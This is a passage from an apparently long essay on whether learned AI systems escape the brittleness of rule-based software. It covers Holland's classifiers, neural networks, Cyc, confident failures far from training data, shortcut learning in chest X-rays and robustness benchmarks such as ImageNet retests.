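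Rules can also become too general. Suppose the rule ### earns 100 in half of all situations and 0 in the rest, an average of 50, while a correct rule for one of the remaining situations always earns 40. If fitness measures average earnings, the general rule can displace the specific one, and the system will then get a case wrong that it used to get right. Stewart Wilson's XCS, a 1995 classifier system, instead rates rules by how accurately they predict their earnings. The general rule predicts 50 and is off by 50 every time, while the specific rule's prediction is exact. XCS solved several standard test problems optimally, and its users could often learn about a problem by reading the rules it produced.

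### Knowledge held in connections

Holland and his coauthors rejected conventional AI as too brittle and neural networks as too amorphous, according to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who reviewed *Induction*. Other researchers chose neural networks. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) presented the work of a group that modeled thought with networks of simple units, each of which raises or lowers the activity of others.

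The first chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, observes that people draw on many kinds of knowledge to understand everyday situations. Someone who knows about birthday parties and about restaurants can imagine a child's birthday party in a restaurant without having been to one. They won't expect a game of pin the tail on the donkey, and they will have an idea of who pays the bill. AI researchers had tried to store such knowledge as scripts, one for each standard situation, and one of their greatest difficulties had been getting the scripts to interact.

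One of the chapter's examples is a network that recognizes printed words, in which units for letters and units for whole words reinforce each other. The researchers gave it YEAD, which is not a word, with the second letter partly hidden so that it could be an E or an F. The letters partly activate YEAR, which shares its first three letters, and BEAD, DEAD, HEAD and READ, which share the last three. All of these words support E in second place and no close match supports F, so the network settles on E. It behaves as if it had a rule about English spelling, although the researchers did not give it one.

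Another example is a network that stores facts about 27 imaginary members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each person has a unit connected to units for his name, gang, age group, education, marital status and occupation. If a question activates the units for "Shark" and "in his 20s", they activate the unit for Ken, the only person who fits, and Ken's unit then activates his other properties. A rule that required all of Ken's properties would have found nobody, because the question gave only two of them.

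McClelland and his coauthors called this graceful degradation. A misleading cue weakens the correct memory's activation, but does no serious harm unless it makes the cues point to somebody else. That can easily happen when the stored cases are similar, so the network tolerates errors only to the extent that the cases differ from one another. Suppose the question describes a single Shark in his 20s and wrongly adds that he is a bookie. Ken, a burglar, matches three of the four cues, but so do Ike and Neal, two single Sharks in their 30s who are bookies. On a simple count of matches, the one mistake leaves Ken tied with them.

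The network can also answer questions nobody anticipated. Activating only the "Jet" unit most strongly activates the properties "single," "in his 20s" and "junior high school education." Each is true of 9 of the 15 Jets, though no one Jet has all three. When the researchers removed Lance's occupation, the units for similar people filled it in as "burglar." The user sees such a guess in the same form as a stored fact. This one was correct, but the researchers acknowledged that nothing guarantees it.

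In the Jets and Sharks network, each person has his own unit. In the distributed networks that interested the group more, every fact is spread over many connections, and each connection contributes to many facts. Learning changes the strengths of the connections, with the goal of making the network act as though it knew the rules. Kim Plunkett's introduction, also called *Parallel Distributed Processing*, uses "graceful degradation" for what happens when units or connections are damaged. Since no fact depends on a single unit, losing a few units makes the whole network slightly worse. This is closer to the fail-soft design that Parnas discussed, but it concerns faults in the machine, whereas the Jets and Sharks example concerns faults in the input. A network could survive the loss of a tenth of its units and still give a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question.

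### Writing the common sense down

Doug Lenat saw the same weakness but chose the opposite remedy. In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd described a project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to build a very large knowledge base of facts and rules of thumb over the next decade. They wrote that large software had always been brittle on problems its builders had not foreseen. They also quoted McCarthy's 1983 statement that expert systems "usually do not recognize their own limitations".

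Lenat and his colleagues observed that people whose specialist knowledge fails fall back on more general knowledge. They may use facts from an encyclopedia, or common sense that encyclopedia writers assume, such as knowing that an object cannot be in two places at once. They may also draw an analogy with a distant field. A physician with no good treatment might think of the disease as an enemy, which would suggest containing it. If Cyc contained the analogy between medicine and war, and a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, it could detect that medicine had no matching rule and propose one.

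A later paper from the project, *Common Sense Reasoning*, gives the example of a program with many handwritten rules about skin diseases. The rules are useless for objects outside that field. Cyc's remedy would be to add knowledge such as "Inanimate objects don't get diseases", which would help if someone used the program on a rusty car.

The 1985 paper also shows how much work this takes. When the team tried to enter the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, they found six things it could mean. For instance, the wings might be small compared with a meter stick, with other water birds' wings, or with the rest of the grebe's body. The intended meaning was that grebes have small wings for their body size compared with typical water birds. Each of the six meanings needed its own kind of entry in the knowledge base.

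Cyc therefore kept the premise that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had attacked, that people can write common sense down. Lenat and his colleagues thought expert systems had gaps because they had too few general rules. They had considered machine learning and judged that it failed to scale up because the programs started with too little knowledge of the world. As they put it, the more we know, the more we can learn. Lenat (1995) recalled that handwritten knowledge was supposed to provide a critical mass, after which the system would begin to learn more by itself in the mid-1990s. He and Shepherd had started in 1984 because they saw no other way forward, although they thought they would probably fail.

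### Why examples can cover cases nobody listed

Developers now usually train a large neural network on a huge, general collection of text or images, a step called pretraining, and then adapt it to a particular job. The network begins the second stage with the broad knowledge Lenat wanted, without anyone having to work out the meanings of individual sentences by hand.

Suppose a program looks for breathing problems in patients' notes. A handwritten rule that searches for "short of breath" will miss a patient who wrote "winded". A network turns each phrase into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates its answer from those numbers. During pretraining, the two phrases appeared in similar contexts, near words about stairs, running and chests, so the network gave them similar numbers. The numbers in the table are invented. To score a phrase, the network adds 4 times the first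 number and −4 times the second, then converts the total into a probability with the formula used for pneumonia.

| Phrase | Representation | Total | Probability of a breathing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| short of breath | 0.9, 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| winded | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| hungry | 0.1, 0.9 | −3.2 | 0.04 |

Even if the second stage of training included only notes that said "short of breath", the program handles "winded" because pretraining had already given the two phrases similar representations. The pretraining text only had to be broad enough to contain "winded", so the developers didn't need to think of the word.

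Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were right that nobody giving directions to a friend can list everything that might go wrong. Probably the best reply to the argument about the fallen tree is that people have written about fallen trees, flat tires and missed turns in letters, novels, accident reports and complaints to the local council. A network can learn from these how people usually deal with a blocked road, even though none of the writers was trying to state a rule about common sense. It can also combine the blocked road with another unusual circumstance, as with the birthday party in the restaurant, even if no document mentions both.

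Broad pretraining makes a model familiar with more situations, but only those that somebody has recorded, so it is a weaker answer to Denning's example of diseases that nobody yet understood.

Another difficulty is that many generalizations can fit the same examples. Suppose every warhead in a training set is hot and heavy, and every decoy is cold and light. "Hot objects are warheads" and "heavy objects are warheads" both fit the examples perfectly, but they disagree about an object that is cold and heavy. The examples don't determine which is right, so the answer depends on details of the network and the training procedure. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who had spoken at the 1985 panel on expert systems, thought neural networks were a better model of human skill than rules were. Even so, in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, they wrote that the problem AI then faced was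 getting a network to generalize as people do. They recommended training it in the order in which people learn, starting with facts and rules and moving on to whole situations. More varied examples also help, because a single heavy decoy would rule out "heavy objects are warheads".

### Does a continuous function answer Parnas?

The arguments so far concern knowledge and do not address Parnas's separate argument about discontinuity. A neural network seems to belong with the analog systems he contrasted with software. It multiplies, adds and applies smooth or nearly smooth functions, and McClelland (2015) described such models as "continuous, stochastic, non-linear systems". If Parnas distrusted software because its functions are discontinuous, it might seem that he should have trusted a network more.

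He also described hybrid systems, such as a circuit with diodes, which let current through in only one direction. Such a circuit has a few operating states and is continuous within each, so an engineer can analyze the states one by one. Many current networks are built similarly. Their units pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into 0, so each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a weighted sum. The network's output doesn't jump when a unit switches, because the unit's own output at that point is 0 either way. That is an improvement on ordinary branching software. But Parnas's method depended on there being few states, and a network with 100 such units can have up to 2^100 on-off patterns, although the inputs may not be able to produce all of them.

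The steep fever score in the previous section showed that a continuous function can change very quickly. The Lipschitz constant measures how quickly. It is the smallest number L for which the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y| for all inputs x and y.

If L is 10, an input change of 0.1 can move the score by 1, from "certainly not" to "certainly". The original fever score, 1/(1 + e^(−2(T − 38))), has an L of 0.5 per degree, so an error of 0.1 °C in the reading changes it by at most 0.05. Replacing the 2 with 1,000 raises L to 250. Each layer of a network can magnify the differences it receives, so ten layers that can each double a difference could together multiply it by as much as 1,024.

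Steepness can also come from inputs with many parts, because small changes to each part add up. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and a score gives each pixel a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Suppose also that the total is −5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.007. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10, to 5, and the probability becomes 0.993. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two images. People who craft images to fool classifiers rely on this effect, which shows that real networks can be steep.

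If the 10,000 changes go up or down at random, however, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 0.1. This favors the argument for learning, because it suggests that natural variation is much less dangerous than the worst case. But natural changes are seldom completely random. Fog, for example, brightens or dims large areas of an image together, so its effect could lie anywhere between the two results and has to be measured.

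Some tasks require a steep function. "Fever" and "no fever" differ by two letters, but a program that reads patients' notes should respond to them very differently.

The decision still jumps even when the score is smooth. A defense system that fires when its score exceeds 0.5 will fire at 0.501 but not at 0.499. No design can avoid this, because turning a continuous score into a choice between firing and holding requires a boundary somewhere. The same is true of an analog thermostat. A language model makes such choices repeatedly, picking one word or word fragment at a time and adding it to its input, so a tiny difference in the first score can lead to a completely different answer.

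Continuity also guarantees little about inputs far from the tested ones. With an L of 0.5 per degree, the fever score at a tested temperature limits the score at nearby temperatures, but only up to 2 degrees away. Beyond that, the score can take any value from 0 to 1. Even a score within the limit can be wrong. A network that predicts a car's stopping distance and has learned only from wet roads at 2 °C and above may predict nearly the same distance at −1 °C as at 2 °C, as continuity suggests. But stopping distance rises abruptly when the water freezes, and the car will need several times the predicted distance.

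Parnas praised analog systems on the condition that engineers designed them to keep their components always within normal operating range, and tested that they did. A circuit's range is a set of limits on a few voltages and temperatures, but nobody has a comparable list for a network that reads text or images.

Even inside the range, smoothness makes testing practical only when there are few inputs. Checking the fever score from 35 to 42 °C in steps of 0.1 takes 71 tests, and the score for any untested reading is then within 0.025 of the score for the nearest tested one. An image has thousands of inputs, but even ten inputs with 71 values each have about 3.3 × 10^18 combinations, which would take a computer about a century to check at a billion per second.

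### The premises that learning is supposed to remove

Parnas's essay on artificial intelligence, the assessment of Strategic Computing and Denning's article all relied on the premise that a program has only the knowledge people have managed to state as rules. The case for learning is mainly an argument against that premise. Holland's classifiers weakened it by letting a program write its own rules, and neural networks dropped the rules altogether. The Cyc project accepted the premise and tried to state enough knowledge. The case for learning is convincing wherever the examples include the kinds of variation the system will meet, and it also covers new combinations of familiar things.

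The argument also challenges Parnas's premise that a program's behavior in one case is a poor guide to its behavior in a similar one. A network's score does satisfy his continuity condition, but how well tests predict a new case depends on how steep the function is and how far the new case is from the tested ones.

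## The case that learned systems fail silently and with confidence

In December 2018, thirty years after Denning recommended that machines learn, he and Ted Lewis published a column expressing doubts about neural networks, which people were by then using for medical diagnosis and for aiming weapons. They asked, "How can we trust the networks?" Their answer, as quoted by Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun (2019) in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, was that a network is quite reliable on inputs from its training set, but critical systems will meet new situations, and there are many examples of networks responding poorly to those.

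When a network meets such a situation, it multiplies and adds as usual instead of stopping, and the result has the same form as any other. Critics who make the strongest case against learned systems accept that examples make failures rarer. They object that the remaining failures look like successes, and that people stop checking a program that is nearly always right.

### Programs that almost always work

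Parnas had made this complaint a year before Denning, in his column *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He had studied under some of AI's founders but distrusted heuristic programs. He argued that people can use rules of thumb safely because most people ignore a rule that suggests something stupid, whereas a computer carries out its program regardless. Developers should therefore document which cases a program can handle, he said, adding, "Truly trustworthy programs warn their users whenever they are applied outside that domain."

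He allowed heuristics in two situations. In the first, several answers are acceptable and the heuristic only chooses among them or ranks them. In the second, the heuristic speeds up a search that will end either with a solution or with the finding that none exists. For example, a route planner may guess which roads to try first if it later rules out the others. A bad guess slows the search but does not change the answer.

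Parnas thought that programs that learn did not belong in this safe category. They can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best, and their experience may be incomplete or biased, so they "may fail in unusual situations". His example was a small box that a fellow student, Robert Dupchak, built around 1964 to play penny matching, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices agree. The box stored its opponent's past choices and played as if the patterns would repeat. It beat the students consistently, but anyone who knew how it worked could have beaten it.

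Another story in the column shows why the warning he wanted is hard to provide. A thesis presented an AI program that took a grammar and generated a parser, the part of a compiler that works out the structure of a text. The computer scientist Robert Floyd objected that nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle. A program can't warn users that they have left its domain if its developers don't know where the domain ends. A learned classifier's domain is roughly whatever resembles its training data, and nobody has defined "resembles" precisely enough for a program to check.

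He also wrote that some AI programs are dangerous because they almost always work. People learn to depend on them, and "A failure may go undetected". Suppose a physician uses a diagnostic program for 50 cases a day, and it is wrong once in 1,000 cases. It will give her a wrong answer about every 20 working days. If she double-checks one case in 20, she will catch an error about every 400 working days. If the program were wrong one time in ten, it would make five errors a day, and the same checks would catch one about every four days. She would soon stop trusting the worse program, so it would be less likely to mislead her.

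Parnas (2018), in *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a talk in Montreal, argued that whoever builds a device for others has a duty to know when it is trustworthy and to tell users when it is not. He did not object to a personal assistant that sometimes gives an irrelevant answer, since nobody is harmed.

Parts of the column are out of date. Parnas cited the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out as evidence that computers could not recognize characters well, and wrote that conventional algorithms generally did better than neural networks. Networks now read such letters easily. But his argument about undetected failures becomes more persuasive as programs improve, at least until their errors are so rare that nobody needs to check.

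### Letters to the editor

In a letter challenging Parnas, printed as *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Uri Kartoun doubted that AI was a special danger. He wrote that people had done enormous harm with swords, rope and horses, and that the simplest devices could be a greater threat than any undefined "super AI". He proposed an equation for estimating the risk, modeled on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy that might be sending signals. Parnas replied that Kartoun was wrong to attribute to him the fear that AI would make people superfluous. He was worried about untrustworthy programs, and he argued that no formula could reliably predict the risk of using AI without a definition of it.

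Zhou and Sun thought Parnas had understated the problem. He had written in a February 2019 letter that a network may fail unexpectedly on data "radically different from its training set." They replied that it can also fail on data almost identical to that set. They had tested the software that Baidu's Apollo self-driving system uses to detect obstacles by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They took scans from Apollo's own training data, each with more than 100,000 points, and added 10 random points outside the area where the car was driving. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the software then missed an obstacle on the road. One added point was enough to cause the failure in 24 of those tests, and two were enough in the other three. A speck in the air could produce such a point.

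Zhou and Sun found that one tiny particle can make the system miss an obstacle, though only some particles do. Of the 10,000 points they scattered, they identified 24 that were sufficient alone, or about one in 400. Still, the failure is both silent and abrupt. Parnas described the same abrupt behavior in conventional software in 1985, and a network's continuous functions were supposed to make it less likely.

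Lewis and Denning agreed completely. They added that this was one reason Parnas had called for skilled programmers instead of neural networks, since people can verify a program and fix its bugs. Parnas replied that Zhou and Sun's point applied to any program whose developers don't know exactly what it will do, not only to neural networks. He had heard network researchers say with apparent pride that their devices surprised them, and thought a good engineer would be ashamed of that. He also admitted that most systems are so complex and badly structured that their developers rarely know exactly what they will do.

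If, as he admits, developers seldom know what their conventional programs will do in all circumstances, then learned systems fail his standard, but so does nearly all other software. Failing it therefore doesn't show that learned systems are worse. To show that, a critic has to identify something about learned systems that hides their errors.

### What Brian Cantwell Smith conceded

Brian Cantwell Smith was one of the three critics who wrote in 1985 that nobody could put common sense into rules. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he accepts that learning removed much of that difficulty. Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a long blog review, quotes the book's main passages.

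Smith thought the first wave of AI failed because it assumed the world consists of distinct objects with clear properties and relations. He compared the world to a group of islands. How many there are depends on how small an outcrop counts as an island, and there is probably no definite answer. A program that stores "there are 12 islands" has lost the detail that made the question hard. Neural networks, the second wave, find weak correlations among huge numbers of variables, such as the pixels of a picture, and can keep far more detail. Smith took their success at recognizing images as evidence that the world really is that rich.

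But the abstract of a talk Smith gave at the Santa Fe Institute classes both first- and second-wave AI as "reckoning", the calculative rationality at which computers excel. He thought both lacked "judgment". A system with judgment can tell an object from a representation of it, defers to the object when the two disagree, and cares about the difference.

Smith's example is a computer that copies a file to "the USB stick in slot A". Just before it starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Smith argues that it could not have done otherwise, because it cannot distinguish the stick its user meant from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive".

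Learned systems may fail silently because detecting a mistake requires comparing a representation with the thing it represents. A classifier has only the numbers it received, so if they are misleading, it has nothing to check them against.

A designer could tell the computer to check the stick's serial number. Because the check only adds to the description, a trickster who copied serial numbers could still fool the computer, but that trickster would fool most people too. However, a person who hears about the swap understands at once that her file is in the wrong place. This seems a real difference, but Smith gave no test that an outsider could use to decide whether a system has judgment, and the Drossbucket reviewer could not tell which parts of the account were specific mechanisms and which were a general vision. The argument also does not predict how often a system without judgment will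 be wrong.

Smith said he was terrified "that we will rely on reckoning systems in situations that require genuine judgment". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeats the warning in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), her tribute to him after his death, and writes that it applies as strongly as ever. She grants that reckoning systems can now win gold medals in mathematics competitions and converse fluently. She responds to the idea that a network can learn common sense from text by arguing that people did the hard part, dividing the world into things worth writing about, before the network was trained on any of it.

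### Choosing from a fixed list

Engineers can point to more concrete reasons for silent failure, and one of them is the form of the output. A classifier has a fixed list of categories and calculates a score for each. It usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which extends the pneumonia formula to several categories:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K)).

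Here f_k is the score for category k, and K is the number of categories. The probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose the categories are bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and healthy lungs, and an X-ray gets scores of 2, 0 and −1. The probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Another image gets −8, −10 and −11, perhaps because it shows a knee and has hardly any of the features the network detects. Its probabilities are the same, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. An image that fits every category poorly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that fits a category well.

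Mitchell illustrates the difficulty by retelling a children's story. In a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, the Muppet Grover walks through rooms for particular kinds of things until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Developers can add an "everything else" category to a classifier, but they have to collect examples for it, and those examples will not cover things they didn't think of.

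This mechanism matters less for a language model, because its fixed list consists of words and word fragments. It can combine these into "I don't know", though it may not do so when it should.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

The broken thermometer that produced near-certainty of a fever was a small example of a general result. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this result for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the on-off units described in the previous section.

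Each pattern of on and off units defines a region of possible inputs, and within a region every category's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input plus a constant. The theorem assumes that no two categories have exactly the same weights in any region. Under that assumption, for almost any input, multiplying every number in it by an ever larger factor makes the network's probability for one category approach 1.

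The proof relies on there being finitely many regions, each of them convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. If you move in a straight line from zero through x and beyond, you can never return to a region you have left, so you eventually enter one that you never leave. Every score then changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two categories tie for the steepest rise, the steepest one pulls ahead of the others by an ever larger margin, and softmax converts a large margin into a probability near 1.

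Suppose that in the last region the score for "cat" rises by 0.3 for each unit of α and the score for "dog" by 0.1. Ignoring the constants, the scores are 3 and 1 at α = 10, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. At α = 50 the scores are 15 and 5, and the probability has risen to 0.99995, even though the input has become steadily less like any photograph of a cat.

The condition about weights is mild, since a normally trained network would hardly ever give two categories identical weights. "Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two categories tie for the steepest rise. A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover images. It also doesn't cover most current language models, which use smoother units and rescale the numbers passed between layers.

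Hein and colleagues therefore trained networks on image collections with ten categories each and recorded the average probability the networks gave their top category. A completely unsure network would give 0.10.

| Trained on | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.65 (clothing) | 0.46 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.73 (animals and vehicles) | 0.72 |
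| Animals and vehicles | 0.95 | 0.80 (house numbers) | 0.83 |

Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, but how useful this was for rejecting them varied. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the digit network also accepted 12% of the clothing images, while the network for animals and vehicles accepted 78% of the house numbers. When the researchers searched for noise images that would score highly, the confidence of all the networks rose to almost 100%.

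Learned systems need not be overconfident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, an older design, give all categories nearly equal probabilities there. Each unit in such a network responds to how close the input is to one training example, and its response fades to nothing with distance, so every score is near 0 when the input is far from all the examples.

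The researchers tried adding noise images to the training of ReLU networks. They searched near each noise image for the version on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to give all categories equal probability for that version. The network for animals and vehicles still made about as many errors on familiar images, 8.4% instead of 8.9%. Its average confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers, and to 0.10 on noise. But on a second collection of everyday photographs, with different categories, its confidence stayed at 0.76. The training made the network less confident about images that look nothing like its training images, but did not help with images that look similar and belong to none of its categories. A new disease will usually produce images of the similar kind, since it will look more like known diseases than like noise.

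### Right for the wrong reason

The first two mechanisms involve inputs outside every category the system has learned. Shortcut learning can also make a system fail silently on an ordinary input, because its earlier correct answers depended on a pattern that no longer holds.

The best-known demonstrations come from chest X-rays. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used about 158,000 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

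About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A program could therefore do well on the combined images by identifying each one's hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn to do this, since another network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image, and differences in the token between hospitals were one clue.

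A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only about 1% of those images showed pneumonia. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals caused the gap, the researchers built training sets that varied only in that difference. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on images from the two hospitals. A tenfold difference improved its performance on images from the two hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

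The damage was not universal. In two of the five comparisons between home and outside hospitals, the researchers found no significant drop.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, 2021) describes a purer case. Early in the pandemic, developers often took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their images of healthy or otherwise ill patients from another, so every difference between the collections was a clue to the diagnosis. DeGrave and his coauthors trained networks on data assembled this way. The networks had an AUC close to 1 on held-out images from the same collections, but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The researchers then used techniques that show which parts of an image influence a network's output, and found that these included text markers near the edges and the position of the patient's shoulders,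 as well as the lungs.

They warned that testing in another hospital, the obvious remedy, may not reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut may also work there. If technicians at both hospitals photograph the sickest patients lying down, a network that has learned to recognize the posture will pass the test but fail on a mild case photographed standing up.

Both studies used networks that are now several generations old. But the fault was in how people had gathered the images, so a newer network trained on the same two collections would have the same clues. A physician reading the output would have seen only a probability, and could not have told from it whether the network had relied on the lungs or on the metal token.

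### The network that learned the weather

People often illustrate shortcut learning with an older story in which the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies every photograph correctly, including some that the researchers kept out of the training set, but then fails completely on new ones. Somebody notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to recognize the weather.

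The story probably never happened, but its point is sound. Photographs held back from the same two days share the flaw, so testing on them cannot reveal it.

In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman traced the tank story to a 1992 article by Dreyfus and Dreyfus on artificial experts. The article calls the story a "legend" and sets it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network. Hubert Dreyfus printed nearly the same words in a book that year but left out "the legend of", so the story read as fact. Neither version cites a source. Kaufman also noted that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none had come forward to describe it. In 2017 he added that a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall might be the origin.

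Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many more versions, none earlier than 1992 apart from two related anecdotes from the 1960s. The tanks were photographed on a sunny day in some versions and a cloudy day in others. Marvin Minsky said that two rolls of film had come out differently, and in Blay Whitby's version the network detected whether the shadows were from the morning or the afternoon. In other versions the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood models. Branwen concludes that the story probably began with a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early research on networks. Fredkin recalled suggesting that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. According to Branwen, the researchers had assembled their photographs in a way that avoided this problem.

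So the story is evidence only of what people feared about neural networks, not of what any network did. The same thing has happened to a more recent example. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would spot the flaw when shown explanations of its answers. Almost all did. A year later, an article described it as a network that had accidentally learned the wrong thing.

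Branwen thinks bias in training data is a real problem but that the tank story exaggerates it. The X-ray studies support the claim that the problem is real, since they describe the same flaw using data that anyone can examine. It is harder to say how common the flaw is in systems people actually use, because researchers have good reasons to publish the striking cases.

### Engineers who want guarantees

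Some of the most persistent critics work on vehicles and weapons. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, argues in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) that learned vision is brittle, as rule-based systems were said to be.

Cummings attributes such failures to the way learned systems reason from the bottom up, from pixels to edges to objects. People also reason from the top down, using what they expect to find. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver can infer where the line continues, and she can recognize a stop sign behind a branch even if she has never seen one hidden in quite that way. When a learned system fails in such a case, developers collect more examples of it, which Cummings calls "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". Parnas had made much the same complaint about expert systems.

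Some of Cummings's account fits the image classifiers of the time better than the broadly pretrained models described in the previous section, which bring general knowledge to a new task. Her accident reports don't depend on that account. In several fatal crashes, Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, failed to detect objects directly in the car's path, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Cummings attributes the deaths partly to inattentive drivers who didn't realize that the cars still needed their judgment. After a system had handled the road well for hours, they saw no reason to look up. This is the dependence that worried Parnas.

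In her keynote slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) returned to the subject with crash data for self-driving cars in California from 2022 and 2023. She included "AI blind spots" alongside human behavior and the environment as things that designers and testers have to consider.

Lohn (2020) made a different criticism, arguing that deep networks don't necessarily work well within some bounds and poorly outside them, as brittleness implies. They may cope with inputs outside the bounds. They also fail orders of magnitude more often inside the bounds than the systems that regulators certify for critical uses, even when the test cases come from the same source as the training data. The digit classifier trained by Hein and colleagues got 0.51% of its familiar test images wrong, which is excellent for a classifier. If a certifying body allowed one failure in 10,000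 uses, the network would fail at 51 times the allowed rate.

If Lohn is right that errors also occur on familiar cases, the silent-failure argument can't rest only on the difficulty of detecting unfamiliar ones, because even a perfect detector would miss some of the errors. The user would need some sign that a particular answer is wrong, and neither the input's distance from the training data nor a warning about the system's domain would provide one.

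The objection still applies to general-purpose models. New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that they cannot yet meet the standard for safety-critical uses, and that machine learning should provide performance guarantees and make harmful outputs less likely and less severe. A performance guarantee has to specify the inputs it covers. For a system that processes photographs or ordinary language, someone would first have to answer Floyd's question about the parser program and describe the cases the system can handle.

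## How far accuracy falls when conditions change

Nobody has yet answered Floyd's question for programs that process photographs or ordinary language. But researchers can give such a program unfamiliar cases of a particular kind and measure how much its accuracy falls. If learning from examples removes brittleness, accuracy should fall gradually as the cases become less familiar.

Researchers measure the drop in accuracy with two test sets. The familiar set is a part of the original data that they set aside before training. The shifted set has the same task under different conditions, such as photographs from another source or with fog. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of the familiar images and 75% of the shifted ones has lost 15 percentage points.

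An average drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the decline is gradual. Suppose two classifiers are each 90% accurate in clear weather. In light, moderate and thick fog, one scores 85%, 80% and 75%, and the other scores 90%, 90% and 60%. Both average 80% in fog, but the first declines steadily and the second drops only in thick fog. An average can also hide a classifier's failure at one hospital if it does well at nine others.

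### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for most of the 2010s it was the main test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and hired workers on the same crowdsourcing site, with the same instructions, to check the labels. They also remade the test set of CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten categories.

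Every classifier did worse on the new images. On ImageNet the losses were 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best network's top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equated with about five years of progress.

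The researchers considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Chance was too small to explain it, since a test set of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. Years of adjusting networks to do well on the same test images may have inflated the original scores, but then the newest networks, which had been adjusted the most, should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than older ones. The remaining explanation was that the new images were a little harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

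No classifier's accuracy collapsed, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. But the best ImageNet network's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, even though the researchers had tried hard to avoid any shift. The best CIFAR-10 network lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but it made almost three times as many mistakes. Recht and colleagues called this sensitivity to small details of how people select images "brittleness". Their experiment compares only two conditions, so it can't show whether accuracy would fall steadily or suddenly as images became harder.

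### Fog, blur and noise in five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, varied the strength of the shift. They used software to damage ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways, including snow, fog, several kinds of blur, and the grainy noise of a camera in poor light, each at five strengths from barely visible to severe. The networks they tested had trained only on clean photographs.

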